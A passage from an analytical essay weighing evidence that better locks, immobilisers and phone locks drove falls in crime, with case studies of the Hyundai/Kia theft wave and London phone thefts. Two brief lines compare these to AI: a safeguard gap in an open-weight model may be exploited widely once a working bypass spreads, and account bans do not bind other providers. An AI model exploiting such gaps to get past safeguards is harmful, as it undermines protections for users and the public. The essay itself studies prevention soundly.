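The last row is the most persuasive. Better locks do nothing about a burglar who walks in through an open door, and that kind of burglary did not fall. In their earlier essay, Farrell and his co-authors sorted the same survey's burglaries differently, counting only those involving open doors, keys, deception or pushing past the occupant as unforced. On that count, unforced burglaries fell by 28 percent between 1994 and 2003, while forced ones fell by 59 percent. They took the fall in unforced burglaries as a sign that the benefits of security had spread. Farrell's 2016 paper, however, lists a brief rise in unforced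 burglaries as a sign of displacement. Because the security hypothesis can accommodate a rise, a fall or no change in unforced burglary, that figure alone gives it little support. The hypothesis does clearly predict that forced burglary should fall much more than unforced burglary, and it did on every count.

Other results depend on comparing different kinds of household. Homes with no security had 49 times the burglary risk of homes with window locks, door deadlocks, indoor lights on a timer and outdoor lights on a sensor. Much of that gap could reflect other differences between the households. Tseloni and colleagues note that the poorest households and people who rent are among those most at risk, and that security is unevenly spread. As homes without any security became rare, the remaining ones were probably the most vulnerable in other ways too, which would raise their relative risk even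 if locks had not improved.

A cleaner comparison gives a much smaller effect. According to Tseloni and colleagues, Vollaard and van Ours found that a Dutch rule requiring burglary-proof windows and doors in new homes cut the risk of burglary by 26 percent a year. The rule contributed a net 5 percent to the fall in Dutch burglary over the following decade, a small share partly because it covered only new homes.

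The alarm result is also a reason for caution about the method. In the early 1990s, homes that had an alarm on top of other devices were safer than similar homes without one. By 2008 to 2012 they were less safe. Tseloni and colleagues suggest that an alarm may tell burglars there is something worth stealing, or that insurers' demands led people to fit cheap ones. People who buy alarms may also have more to steal or have already been burgled. If so, the comparison is misleading for alarms and could be for locks too. In 2013, Van Ours and Vollaard knew of no study showing that alarms alone reduce burglary.

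Timing is another difficulty for the security explanation. Morgan and colleagues point out that window and door locks improved gradually through both the rise and the fall in burglary. Much of the gain in protection that Tseloni and colleagues measured came after 2004/05, when burglary had already levelled off. Defenders of the explanation answer that the survey counts locks without recording their quality, and that the spread of double glazing brought much stronger windows and doors. Burglaries through a window fell 70 percent between 1996 and 2008, compared with 20 percent for burglaries by other routes. This answer is reasonable, but it means that the survey did not measure the most important change.

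Tseloni and colleagues conclude that it is "now beyond reasonable doubt" that security played the main role in the fall in burglary. They say their results do not prove the hypothesis for crime in general. The burglary conclusion seems too strong for a study that could not control for everything else that changed.

### Can preventing car theft prevent violence?

Locks and immobilisers do not directly stop assaults, so Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni propose two links between theft and violence. The "keystone" hypothesis is that stolen cars make other crimes possible. Burglars use them to carry goods, drug buyers and sellers use them to travel, and gangs use them for drive-by shootings, so some of these crimes become harder when stolen cars are scarce. The "debut crime" hypothesis is that criminals often start with car theft, so a teenager who can't steal a car may never begin a criminal career.

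Some evidence supports each. Morgan and colleagues cite interviews from 1993 in which many car thieves said they stole cars to commit other crimes or to sell what was inside. In the United States, the rate of violence has followed the rate of car theft with a lag of about two years. Research on criminal careers shows that most persistent offenders commit mainly property crime and some violence. Owen and Cooper found that people whose first offence was robbery or vehicle theft were the most likely to become chronic offenders.

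All of this evidence is indirect. Nobody has followed teenagers whom immobilisers stopped from stealing a car to see what they did instead. People whose first offence is car theft may have been likely to keep offending anyway, in which case preventing the theft would not prevent their later crimes. The debut hypothesis also faces an objection that Farrell and his co-authors raise against the abortion and lead-poisoning theories. Offending fell among older people too, and older offenders had already made their debut. Farrell and his co-authors reply that the fall was greatest among adolescents, which fits the hypothesis.

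Canada fits the keystone hypothesis poorly. According to Morgan and colleagues, most recorded theft and violence there began falling around 1991, but car theft rose until 1996 and did not fall sharply until about 2007. Other crime therefore fell for years without any help from a drop in car theft. Farrell and his co-authors use Canada to reject explanations specific to the United States, but acknowledge that its late fall in car theft is an anomaly for their own. In England and Wales, vehicle theft peaked before or at the same time as burglary and other theft in only 15 of 42 police force areas. Morgan and colleagues found "little convincing evidence" that car security had reduced other kinds of crime.

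The Home Office discussion paper *Opportunity/security as a driver of crime* was similarly doubtful. The trade magazine Professional Security reported the paper's view that the link between immobilisers and other theft was a largely untested assumption, and that thieves were equally likely to have switched to stealing something else.

### Crime fell before most cars were protected

Even for car theft, the timing is hard to reconcile with the security explanation. When vehicle crime in England and Wales turned down in 1993, fewer than 5 percent of vehicles had an electronic immobiliser, by Morgan and colleagues' estimate. Theft rates then fell sharply for cars without security as well as for protected ones. Thieves probably would not have given up on cars in general because of a device so few cars had, so a diffusion of benefits from protected cars to unprotected ones is an unlikely explanation.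 Central locking and alarms were more common, but they had been spreading in the early 1990s while thefts rose sharply.

Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni argue that the timing fits. They extended survey figures on immobilisers from 1999 onwards backwards in time and estimated that the devices began to spread in 1993, just as theft began to fall. Van Ours and Vollaard objected that the survey figures are poor, since many owners did not know that their car had an immobiliser. Even with better figures, matching dates would not be enough, because a device can start to spread in the year that theft starts to fall and still be too rare to have caused the fall.

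The American case is even harder to explain with the keystone hypothesis. Car theft there began falling in the early 1990s, when hardly any cars had immobilisers, according to Morgan and colleagues. Farrell and colleagues point to a federal law, in force from 1987, that required carmakers to mark parts with identification numbers but exempted some models if anti-theft devices came as standard. Many of those devices may have been immobilisers, but Morgan and colleagues think some may have been simpler electrical systems that thieves could beat more easily. American burglary doesn't support the hypothesis either, because it had already halved between 1973 and 1995.

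### The heroin explanation

The obvious rival explanation in England and Wales is drugs. On this account, many people became addicted within a few years and stole to pay for drugs, and theft fell as their number shrank. *The heroin epidemic of the 1980s and 1990s* (Morgan, 2014) examined whether such a wave of addiction could account for both the rise and the fall in theft. *The Futures Market* (Roberts, 2014) quotes the conclusion that the epidemic "may have had a significant impact on acquisitive crime".

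This would explain why burglary and car theft peaked together, which the security hypothesis can only explain if home and car security improved at the same time or if the benefits of one spread almost at once to the other. It also fits Morgan and colleagues' finding that most of the early 1990s rise in vehicle theft came from stealing for money rather than joyriding. In America, by 2010, people in their forties were more likely to be arrested than people of that age had been when crime was at its peak. Farrell and his co-authors attribute this to the easy crime opportunities of the 1980s, when that generation was young, but an ageing generation of drug users could produce the same pattern.

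Farrell thinks that changes in drug markets cannot explain why attempts fell later than completed crimes. That is a fair objection to heroin as the only cause, but it does not rule out that heroin and security both contributed. Morgan, who also led the Home Office's work on immobilisers, found evidence for both.

### Did crime move online?

Another objection is that some of the crime never went away. Caneppele and Aebi (2019) argue in *Crime Drop or Police Recording Flop?* that the growth of online and hybrid crime contributed to the fall in offline crime. They say the drop was "partially" an illusion.

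Farrell and Birks (2018), in *Did cybercrime cause the crime drop?*, reply that the internet came too late to have caused the drop. In 1993 about 2 percent of people in the United States and Australia had used it, and 0.5 percent in Britain. Poorer households, where more offenders live, generally got access later. Farrell and Birks also doubt that teenage joyriders turned to phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords), and ask why phone theft rose if street criminals were moving online. A move online also wouldn't explain why burglaries with forced entry fell while those without it didn't.

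These replies work well against the idea that the internet started the fall in crime, but less well against the more modest claim that it affected crime later. Online fraud can grow because new offenders take it up, even if no burglars switch to it, and young people who spend their evenings on computers have fewer chances to commit vandalism. In *Further rejection of the cybercrime hypothesis* (2020), Farrell and Birks said that critics making arguments of this kind had misrepresented them and added nothing new.

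The pandemic lockdowns offered a partial test of whether offenders switch between offline and online crime. Buil-Gil, Zeng and Kemp (2021) analysed police records from Northern Ireland between April 2015 and May 2021. Offline crime fell and later returned, but online crime stayed high. If offenders had simply been moving between the two, online crime should have dropped when lockdowns ended. However, the study covers one small place over a short period, and police records miss a great deal of online crime.

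That gap in the records affects estimates of the crime drop's size as well as explanations of its cause. *Measuring cybercrime in Europe*, a book based on a Council of Europe and European Union conference, estimates that cybercrime makes up between a third and more than half of all attempted and completed crimes in Europe, and that most of it is missing from national statistics. Victim surveys, which don't depend on police records, show that burglary and car theft fell, but it is less certain that crime as a whole fell by as much. Aebi, Miró-Llinares and Caneppele try to reconcile the competing explanations in *Understanding Crime Trends in a Hybrid Society*.

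### How much security explains

The case is strongest for car theft. About half of all vehicles had an immobiliser in 2000, and thefts then fell in every police force area in England and Wales for a decade. Morgan and colleagues attribute only a quarter to a half of the total fall in vehicle thefts to immobilisers. They call the estimate exploratory because there was no control group. The lower figure assumes that immobilisers had no effect on burglary.

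Better locks probably reduced burglary too, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. The claim that better security also reduced violence is much weaker, and Farrell and his co-authors recommend pursuing it only with "cautious optimism". Their advice that governments should push companies to design crime out of their products doesn't depend on that claim. Immobilisers prevent enough car theft to justify their cost, even if they prevent no assaults.

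## Hyundai and Kia cars sold without immobilisers

Hyundai and Kia, two linked South Korean carmakers, kept selling cars without immobilisers in the United States long after Europe had made the device compulsory. In 2011 immobilisers were standard on 17 percent of their American models, against 92 percent of models from all other brands, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. The two makers did not fit immobilisers across their whole range until 2023.

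Hyundai and Kia already knew how to build these cars with immobilisers. The same models had them as standard in Canada and Europe, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025).

For most of a decade, the missing immobilisers made little visible difference. Before 2020, American insurers received about as many theft claims for Hyundais and Kias as for the average car, according to *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) from the Highway Loss Data Institute, a nonprofit that pools insurers' claims data.

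### From Milwaukee to the rest of the country

Thefts first surged in Milwaukee, Wisconsin, in November 2020. Hyundais and Kias made up 6 percent of the vehicles reported stolen there in 2019 and 71 percent by April 2021, according to USAFacts' *Car thefts are rising. Is a TikTok challenge to blame?* (2023). Local teenagers known as the Kia Boys had a quick way to start the cars without a key and filmed themselves doing it.

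Knowledge of how to steal the cars spread slowly at first. In Chicago, 90 miles from Milwaukee, thefts of the two makes did not start to rise until almost a year after they had peaked in Milwaukee. Anyone who followed insurance research could have seen the danger by then. In December 2021 the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Hyundai and Kia theft losses* (2021) attributed the thefts to the missing immobilisers, and cited the institute's studies going back to 1996 on how much the device reduced theft losses.

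Chicago police recorded 551 thefts of Hyundais and Kias in the first half of 2022 and 6,250 in the second half, after the videos went viral in June. Thefts in 2022 equalled 10 percent of the city's registered Kias and 7 percent of its registered Hyundais, according to the Illinois Attorney General. In Minneapolis and Saint Paul, thefts of the two makes rose from 384 in 2021 to 3,293 in 2022, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison leads multistate settlement with Hyundai and Kia* (2025).

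### How many thefts the videos added

The videos became popular suddenly, which made a natural experiment possible. Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, compared monthly thefts of Hyundais and Kias with those of all other makes in 60 large cities from January 2021 to August 2023. Journalists at Vice Motherboard had obtained the counts from police departments. Rollins left out Milwaukee, Denver and Los Angeles, where thefts of the two makes had risen before June 2022.

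The main equation is

ln(expected thefts) = β × (Hyundai or Kia, from June 2022) + temperature and unemployment + city and make + month

The last terms adjust for each city's usual level of theft and for anything that affected all makes at once. The estimate of β is 2.02, and e^2.02 is about 7.5, so thefts of Hyundais and Kias over the next 15 months averaged about 7.5 times what they would otherwise have been. That is a rise of more than 650 percent, from roughly 10 thefts a month in each city to 75, or about 64,000 extra thefts in all. The two series had moved in parallel before June 2022, as the method requires.

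The comparison would exaggerate the effect if thieves had switched from other makes to these two, because each switch would count twice. Rollins's theft-rate figures give a rough check. Rollins divides the cities by how closely their residents are connected to Milwaukee's through Facebook friendships, a proxy for how many people were likely to see the videos.

| Monthly thefts per 10,000 people | Before June 2022 | After |
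|---|---|---|
| Close ties to Milwaukee: Hyundai and Kia | 0.22 | 1.76 |
| Close ties to Milwaukee: other makes | 3.57 | 3.51 |
| Weaker ties: Hyundai and Kia | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Weaker ties: other makes | 4.43 | 4.15 |

In the closely connected cities, thefts of other makes barely changed, so nearly all of the increase was additional crime. In the less connected cities, thefts of other makes fell by about half as much as Hyundai and Kia thefts rose. Some thieves may have switched makes, though a general decline in car theft could also explain the drop. Rollins found that, after adjustments, cities with closer ties to Milwaukee had about 55 percent more thefts of the two makes. The gap was widest in the first six months and then narrowed, as one would expect if the less connected cities heard the same news later.

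Cities whose residents have many Facebook friends in Milwaukee also tend to be nearer to it, so some of the knowledge may have spread in person. Rollins checked whether income, poverty, population or earlier crime rates could explain the gap, but it remained large.

A second set of police data, from 825 departments, covered all car theft and other crimes in 2021 and 2022. After the videos spread, car thefts rose 22 percent more in the closely connected places than in the rest. Burglary, violence and drug offences showed no detectable difference. Vandalism rose by 6 percent, probably because of failed thefts.

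Other serious crime did not rise in the months after cars suddenly became much easier to steal, which counts somewhat against the keystone hypothesis that stolen cars make other crimes possible. However, the test is short, and the hypothesis is mainly about offenders other than teenage joyriders. In Minneapolis alone, the Minnesota Attorney General links thefts of the two makes in 2022 to five homicides, 13 shootings, 36 robberies and 265 road accidents. Those numbers may be too small to show up in citywide totals, or some of the shootings and robberies might have happened anyway.

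### A dormant weakness

The cars on the road in the summer of 2022 were mostly the same as the year before, but more people knew how to steal them and had a new reason to, since a video of the theft could win them attention online. The ages of those arrested support this explanation. Before the videos, half of the people arrested for car theft were over 31. Afterwards, arrests in closely connected cities, relative to other cities, rose by 27 percent among minors and 33 percent among people aged 18 to 25, but hardly at all among those aged 31 to 35.

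The weakness was also the same in millions of cars, so a thief who learned the method once could use it on any of them. Brown wanted makers to arrive at different security solutions to avoid this danger. The thieves needed almost no equipment, unlike those who relay a key's signal.

Past theft rates were therefore a poor guide to the risk. A Hyundai manager who looked at American insurance claims in 2018 would have found nothing unusual and could have concluded that the immobiliser was a needless expense. Similarly, if there are few reports of misuse in the first months of an AI model with a known gap in its safeguards, that may only mean that a working method has not spread yet. A method that works on one copy of an open-weight model will work on every identical copy.

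### The software upgrade

In February 2023, more than two years after thefts rose sharply in Milwaukee, Hyundai and Kia began offering owners a free software upgrade. It stops the engine from starting without a key in the ignition, but only if the driver has locked the car with the key fob. IIHS points out that many people use the switch on the door instead, so unlike a true immobiliser, the upgrade depends on the driver's habits. About a fifth of the cars could not take the software, so the makers offered their owners a metal sleeve that protects the ignition lock.

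The Highway Loss Data Institute compared claims for upgraded cars with claims for eligible cars that had not been upgraded. Theft claims include stolen parts and belongings, so the institute also used the size of the payment to estimate thefts of whole vehicles.

| Upgraded cars compared with the rest | Data to December 2023 | Data to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft claims | −53% | −46% |
| Whole-vehicle theft claims | −64% | −52% |
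| Vandalism claims | +61% | +50% |
| Share of eligible cars upgraded | 28–30% | 40–41% |

Vandalism probably rose because thieves broke into upgraded cars but couldn't start them. Upgraded cars carry a window sticker to prevent this, but evidently it often did not. A damaged car costs owners and insurers much less than a stolen one, so they still saved money overall.

The theft figures may somewhat overstate the software's effect. The institute adjusted for the driver's age, sex and marital status, and for where the car was kept, among other things. It could not adjust for carefulness, and owners who take a car to the dealer for a security upgrade may also be more likely to lock it and park it somewhere safe.

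Hyundai and Kia reported in July 2024 that about 60 percent of eligible cars had the upgrade, well above the institute's figure for December 2024. The institute's count of eligible cars may include some already scrapped. Among Hyundais still insured that December, uptake ranged from 42 to 73 percent by state.

The upgrade cannot directly account for most of the fall in thefts on either uptake figure. If 40 percent of cars had it and it cut their theft claims by 46 percent, total claims would fall by 0.40 × 0.46, or about 18 percent. At 60 percent uptake, they would fall by about 28 percent. Claims for the eligible cars fell by around 70 percent between their peak in mid-2023 and December 2024, and they fell for cars without the upgrade too. The Highway Loss Data Institute suggests that the upgrade and wider awareness of it may also have deterred thieves from targeting unprotected cars, which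 criminologists would call a diffusion of benefits. The fad may also have passed. The claims data cannot separate these explanations.

Vehicle thefts have also fallen nationally, from a record 1,020,729 in 2023 to about 659,880 in 2025, according to News 12's *AAA* (2026), which cites the insurers' crime bureau. They fell another 21 percent in the first half of 2026 from a year earlier, according to the National Insurance Crime Bureau's *U.S. Vehicle Thefts Fall 21% in First Half of 2026* (2026). But theft rates for the two makes have not returned to normal. In December 2024 the eligible cars still had 10 or 11 theft claims a year per 1,000 insured cars, compared with fewer than three for cars of the same age from all makers. In Saint Paul they made up 22 percent of stolen vehicles in 2025, up from 3.8 percent in 2020.

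### The settlement of December 2025

State attorneys general alleged that thieves could bypass the software and often did, and that the makers had at first refused the metal sleeve to most owners who wanted one. *Hyundai and Kia on the hook for $500 million-plus* (Dura, 2025) reported that the announcement in Minnesota included a man whose car had been stolen nine times, seven of them after the software fix.

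By Minnesota's count, 35 attorneys general joined the settlement, which requires Hyundai and Kia to fit immobilisers to all future cars sold in the United States. The companies must also offer the sleeve free to owners of all affected cars, including cars that already have the software. Owners have one year to book the repair after receiving a notice, and the companies were to send the notices in early 2026. The companies estimate that fitting every eligible car could cost more than $500 million. They admitted no liability, according to the California Attorney General (2025).

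The settlement sets aside much less for victims, up to $4.5 million, with payments of up to $4,500 for a car that is a total loss and $2,250 for a partial loss, according to the Columbia Gorge News. At the top rate, the money would run out after 1,000 cars. The payments cover only owners who already had the software, or had an appointment to get it, and whose cars thieves targeted on or after April 29, 2025. A separate class action by owners produced a $145 million settlement, which an appeals court upheld in January 2026 (Clough, 2026, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*).

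### Repair against prevention

Nobody has published what an immobiliser would have cost Hyundai and Kia at the factory, but the Dutch ceiling of 50 euros gives a rough upper estimate. At $1.10 to the euro, that is $55 a car, or about $495 million for the roughly 9 million eligible cars sold, according to Dura. This excludes redesign, which should have cost little because the makers already built the same models with immobilisers for other countries.

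Fitting immobilisers at the factory would therefore have cost about as much per car as the makers estimate for the repair. Their $500 million estimate comes to $56 each for 9 million cars. The true cost per repair is probably higher, because many of the older cars are no longer on the road. Shepardson (2025) describes the settlement as covering just over 4 million vehicles, which would make it about $125 each. Still, a factory-fitted immobiliser comes with every new car, whereas a repair happens only if the owner brings the car in. If 40 percent of owners do so, as with the software, the makers will spend about $200 million.

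Adding the $145 million for the class action and $9 million for the states and their consumers brings the total to roughly $354 million, less than prevention would have cost. That total excludes the software campaign, legal fees, damage to the brands and, most importantly, the lawsuits still open. Insurers alone want more than $1 billion back from the makers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Can't Escape Insurers' Claims Over Theft-Prone Cars* (2023). Whether the makers themselves lost money by leaving out immobilisers may depend on how much of that they have to pay.

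Leaving out immobilisers was clearly a bad deal for everyone else. Insurers' claims alone come to about twice the estimated cost of the part. Rollins separately put victims' losses at $210 million in the 60 cities over 15 months, although the study's figures of 64,000 thefts at $3,700 each give about $237 million. The insurers' total includes some of those losses, and neither total includes police time or crash injuries. Owners whose cars weren't stolen also lost money through lower resale values and higher premiums, and some insurers refused new policies on certain models in some areas.

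In Chicago in 2022, a Kia had about a 10 percent chance of being stolen, about 60 times the yearly risk at which the Dutch immobiliser broke even.

### The makers' defence

No American rule required Hyundai and Kia to fit immobilisers. The federal standard requires that removing the key prevent normal starting of the engine, and also prevent steering, forward movement or both, but it lets makers choose how. California alleged in its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* that the cars failed even this standard, but the settlement ended the case without a ruling on the point. Nearly all other carmakers fitted immobilisers without being required to.

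The makers also blame the thieves and the platforms. Hyundai spoke of a "coordinated effort on social media", and Kia said it wanted to work with officials against car theft and the role of social media in encouraging it. Rollins's results partly support them, since the videos clearly increased thefts, and Rollins argues that platforms' attention-seeking algorithms amplified the videos. TikTok later removed such videos. But thefts in Milwaukee had soared before the videos became popular, and the videos had little effect on thefts of makes that had immobilisers.

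The court dispute is about whether a manufacturer must protect strangers from other people's crimes. Hyundai's lawyers argued in 2025 that cities suing over the thefts wanted to impose "a duty to the world", according to *'There Is No Duty To The World,' Hyundai Tells 9th Circ* (Eslinger, 2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, backed the company and argued that a manufacturer does not have such a duty just because a crime is foreseeable.

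So far most of the reported rulings have gone against the makers. In June 2025 a divided federal appeals court let negligence claims by cities in Ohio and Wisconsin continue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025). The court also asked New York's highest court whether carmakers owe such a duty of care under that state's law. Three months later another appeals court revived lawsuits over deaths in crashes caused by car thieves. It held that a jury could find the makers should have known of the link between car theft and accidents, because decades of data on it had led to the federal standard, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Confront Claims in Car Theft Casualty Lawsuits* (2025).

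In September 2026 an appeals court also reinstated claims by about 200 insurers against the Korean parent companies (Santiago, 2026, *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*). The judges cited the decision to leave immobilisers out of American cars while fitting them as standard to the same models in Canada and elsewhere. All of these are preliminary rulings on whether the cases can go ahead, and none finds that the makers were negligent.

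## Phone blacklists, remote locks and the London theft wave

Hyundai and Kia had to wait for owners to bring their cars in for repair, whereas phone makers can send new protections over the internet. They can also refuse to activate a stolen phone anywhere in the world if it contacts their servers. Yet police in London recorded about 80,000 stolen phones in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023, when most British iPhones had a lock meant to make them useless to a thief. Part of the reason is that a phone fits in a small parcel, so thieves can ship it to wherever the protection is weakest and sell it there.

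### What each protection stops

The oldest protection is the blacklist. Every phone's modem has a serial number, the IMEI (International Mobile Equipment Identity). When an owner reports a theft, the mobile network adds the number to a list and stops serving the phone. British networks had blacklists by the early 2000s, and Martin Wrigley, now an MP, says he wrote such a system for the operator Orange in the 1990s.

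A blacklist makes a phone hard to resell at home, but does little once the phone reaches a network that ignores the list. At a parliamentary hearing on June 3, 2025, Darren Scates, head of technology at London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), told MPs that the blacklist run by the GSMA, the operators' trade body, covers about 10 percent of the world's network operators (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Coverage is poor in most of Africa, the Middle East and the Far East. His estimate counts operators, so the share of phone users covered could be quite different. A blacklisted phone can also still use wifi, and thieves can sometimes change its IMEI, the number that identifies it on the list. A ban on an AI account has a similar limit, since it does not bind other providers.

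The activation lock, which Apple introduced in 2013, works in every country. It ties the phone to its owner's Apple account, so a thief who wipes the phone cannot set it up again without the owner's password. It turns on automatically when the owner enables Find My, Apple's tracking service. Android phones have an equivalent called factory reset protection, which is on by default once the owner adds a Google account. Neither lock helps if the owner never turned it on, if the thief gets the password, or if someone finds a flaw in the software.

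For years, thieves could get round Apple's activation lock by watching people type their passcodes in bars and then stealing their phones. The passcode alone was enough to turn off Find My, which also turned off the lock, as MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* (2026) explains. Apple responded with Stolen Device Protection, which adds face checks and a delay.

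According to Apple's *About Stolen Device Protection for iPhone*, when the phone is away from familiar places such as home and work, it requires a face or fingerprint check before it shows saved passwords or erases its contents, and it does not accept the passcode instead. To change the account password, the user has to pass the check, wait an hour and pass it again. The hour gives the victim time to use another device to mark the phone as lost. The passcode still works for purchases with Apple Pay, and the extra checks cannot help if a thief tricks the owner into handing over the account password.

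None of these protections stops a thief from selling the parts. Apple (2025) expects that a phone nobody can reactivate "will most likely be stripped for parts", so in 2024 it extended the lock to some components, including the screen and battery of the iPhone 15 and later models. A phone that detects a part from a locked device warns the customer, and the part may not work properly. Katarina Zotovic, an analyst at the security consultancy S-RM, told MPs that such parts were still usable, with some loss of function.

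### The fall after 2013

Thefts of iPhones fell 40 percent in San Francisco and 25 percent in New York in the year after Apple introduced its lock, and smartphone theft in London halved. These figures became the standard evidence that "kill switches" work. They come from a joint announcement by London's mayor, San Francisco's district attorney and New York State's attorney general, who were all campaigning for laws to make the switches compulsory. Fortune's *Those 'kill switches' on smartphones are working* (2015), a Reuters report, covered the announcement. The laws cannot explain the falls, because Minnesota had passed one only in 2014 and California's had not yet taken effect.

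The comparison is with the same city a year earlier, so it can't separate the lock's effect from that of other changes, such as police operations. Politicians also tend to campaign against a crime when it is unusually common, and unusually high crime rates often fall the next year even without intervention.

The officials also chose which cities to announce. *Smartphone 'Kill Switch' Is No Cure for Crime*, by the telecoms risk specialist Eric Priezkalns, summarises a Wall Street Journal review that included other cities. In the six months after the lock appeared, smartphone crime fell in Austin, Oakland and San Francisco, but the number of stolen iPhones rose 32 percent in Seattle, where iPhones had the same lock. Local conditions can evidently move theft by tens of percentage points, so the San Francisco figure is weak evidence of how much the lock contributed.

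A fairer test would compare thefts of iPhones with thefts of phones that had no such lock, in the same cities and months, much as Rollins compared Hyundais and Kias with other makes. The total number of thefts would show whether thieves had merely switched to stealing other phones.

California's law, which required phone makers to turn the locks on by default, has a mixed reputation. Dion Price, who runs Trustonic, told MPs that the law cut theft by about half but that the effect then faded because no central body kept the system working. Trustonic sells that kind of central system. Price also dated the law to about 2018 or 2019, although California had passed it by early 2015. His account is little more than a reason to look for better data on California.

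### The trade behind the London thefts

Scates told MPs that the number of phones reported stolen in London rose from 64,000 in 2023 to 80,000 in 2024. In *Met chief tells tech giants to make stolen phones ‘unusable bricks’*, Bennett reports that thefts from the person, such as snatching and pickpocketing, rose 33 percent, from 52,820 to 70,249, while robberies, which involve force or the threat of it, fell 22 percent, from 14,326 to 11,125. The increase therefore came from snatched and pickpocketed phones, although the Met says phone robbery still drives a good deal of London's knife crime.

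Stolen phones sold on the street for £300 to £400, while new ones cost £1,000 or more. Commander James Conway, then the Met's lead on phone theft, put their total street value at about £20 million in 2024 and the cost of replacing them at about £50 million. Teenagers on bikes might steal 10 or 20 in one trip, wrap them in foil to block the signal and pass them to middlemen, who sent them abroad. According to Bennett, the Met found Snapchat adverts offering children up to £380 for a single iPhone. Between 2017 and February 2024, thieves took 587,498 phones in London, and the police recovered only 13,998, or 2.4 percent.

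The police gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of about 4,000 stolen phones and asked where the devices had reconnected. Scates said about 75 percent had moved abroad, with some 28 percent going to Algeria and the same share to China and Hong Kong.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts* gives more detail on 4,177 stolen iPhones, probably much the same sample. The activation lock was on in 70 percent of them, yet 84 percent later connected to Apple's network, 80 percent of those overseas. Even if every unlocked phone reconnected, at least 54 percent of the sample must have reconnected despite being locked, which is more than three-quarters of the locked phones.

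A phone that "connected" may not have been reused, so the lock may not have failed as badly as this suggests. Gary Davis, a senior legal director at Apple, told MPs that a phone contacts Apple's servers when someone turns it on, and that Apple then decides whether to activate it. A locked phone stuck on its setup screen in Algiers might therefore count as connected. Conway assumed that about three-quarters of the exported phones were in use overseas, and Scates thought the street price supported this. But according to Price, a screen from an expensive iPhone can be worth several hundred dollars, so the street price doesn't prove that the phones were in use. The Met acknowledged that it was still working with Apple to understand the data.

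The high number of reconnections still supports the police's broader point about blacklists. About 67 percent of the sample reconnected abroad and 17 percent in Britain, roughly what we would expect if British networks blocked most stolen phones and exporters sent them to countries where those blocks didn't apply.

### The request for a cloud block

The Met wanted Apple and Google to refuse their online services to any phone whose IMEI had been reported stolen, wherever the phone was. Scates argued that a smartphone without those services is no longer smart. The Met first made the request in October 2023. That month, companies including Apple, Samsung and Google attended a City Hall meeting announced by the Mayor of London's *Mayor and Met Commissioner convene landmark meeting with world-leading mobile phone companies* (2023). By June 2025 neither Apple nor Google had agreed. The police also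 wanted phones to show their IMEI while locked, so that an officer who stopped a suspect could identify a phone's owner on the spot.

A cloud block would cover some gaps in the activation lock. Someone who gets the owner's password can remove the activation lock for good, but a block tied to the serial number would stay on until the owner or the police lifted it. The block would also cover phones whose owners had never turned the lock on. It would not stop the sale of parts, or the reuse of phones whose IMEI a thief had changed.

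The companies raised several objections, but the MPs interrupted often and gave them little room to explain. Davis worried most about malicious blocking. He said Apple sees over 1,000 attempts a month by people impersonating someone else to get at their data or delete their account, sometimes for blackmail. An easy way to have a phone blocked would give such people another way to harm someone, such as a former partner.

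Scates replied that Vodafone, which already blocks phones by IMEI in Britain, sees no significant abuse, and that a wrongly blocked phone can be unblocked. Vodafone's experience is only partly relevant, because losing access to a mobile network is less serious than losing a phone's online services everywhere. Davis's objection is much weaker when the police make the report, and he said Apple was "not opposed" to that.

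Simon Wingrove, an engineering manager at Google, said that Google could already block a stolen phone through the owner's Google account, rather than by its IMEI, which identifies the modem. The IMEI belongs to the relationship between a customer and a network. The networks built the GSMA's blacklist for their own use, and the industry would have to agree before anyone else acted on it. Wrigley replied that Google could block phones both ways. That seems technically right, since Wingrove never said an IMEI block was impossible. Agreement across the industry would take time, but the police had been asking for 20 months.

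Davis also warned that a focus on IMEIs would neglect the trade in parts, and complained that the police did not send Apple enough requests about stolen phones. The MPs found this complaint evasive, because Scates had just told them that the Met shared every IMEI it received. But Scates had described sending the numbers to the mobile networks, with an offer to pass them on to Apple and Google. When the Met reached an agreement with Apple in 2026, its commissioner said that intelligence would be shared routinely "for the first time", so Davis's complaint seems to have had some merit.

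Zotovic, the independent witness, thought the block would help but would not make a big difference, since phone makers already have their own locks. She also worried that if a measure reduced a phone's value without eliminating it, gangs facing strong demand might steal more phones to make the same money.

Price favoured a chip-level lock that would check a national register of IMEIs when a phone was first turned on. His company already does something like this for networks and shops that sell phones on credit. He said one customer in Mexico was losing 35 percent of its financed phones to theft, fraud and missed payments, and cut that to below 1 percent in 18 months. Thieves moved to competing companies after six to nine months, and theft fell nationally only as those competitors adopted locks too. These are a vendor's figures, and missed payments are a different problem from street robbery.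 Still, the companies that paid for the locks were also the ones losing money when phones disappeared. His proposal would also not protect phones already in use.

### Do the makers profit from theft?

Kit Malthouse, a former policing minister, accused Apple of acting slowly because theft was good for business. He said that if thefts in London stopped, makers would lose £50 million a year in replacement sales, plus the income from services on phones reused abroad. Davis called this "a little unfair" and said that Apple had spent many hundreds of millions on protections. Wingrove argued that Google has an incentive to prevent theft, since customers want secure phones. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked for evidence that buyers switch brands because of theft, and neither company offered any.

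The £50 million overstates what the makers could gain, because some victims buy a used phone or another brand, and it is tiny beside Apple's worldwide sales. Apple may also lose a sale when a buyer in Algiers gets a cheap stolen iPhone instead of a legitimate one. None of this shows that anyone at Apple wanted thefts to continue. The more plausible worry is that the makers can put off a fix because theft costs them so little, while victims, insurers and the police bear most of the cost.

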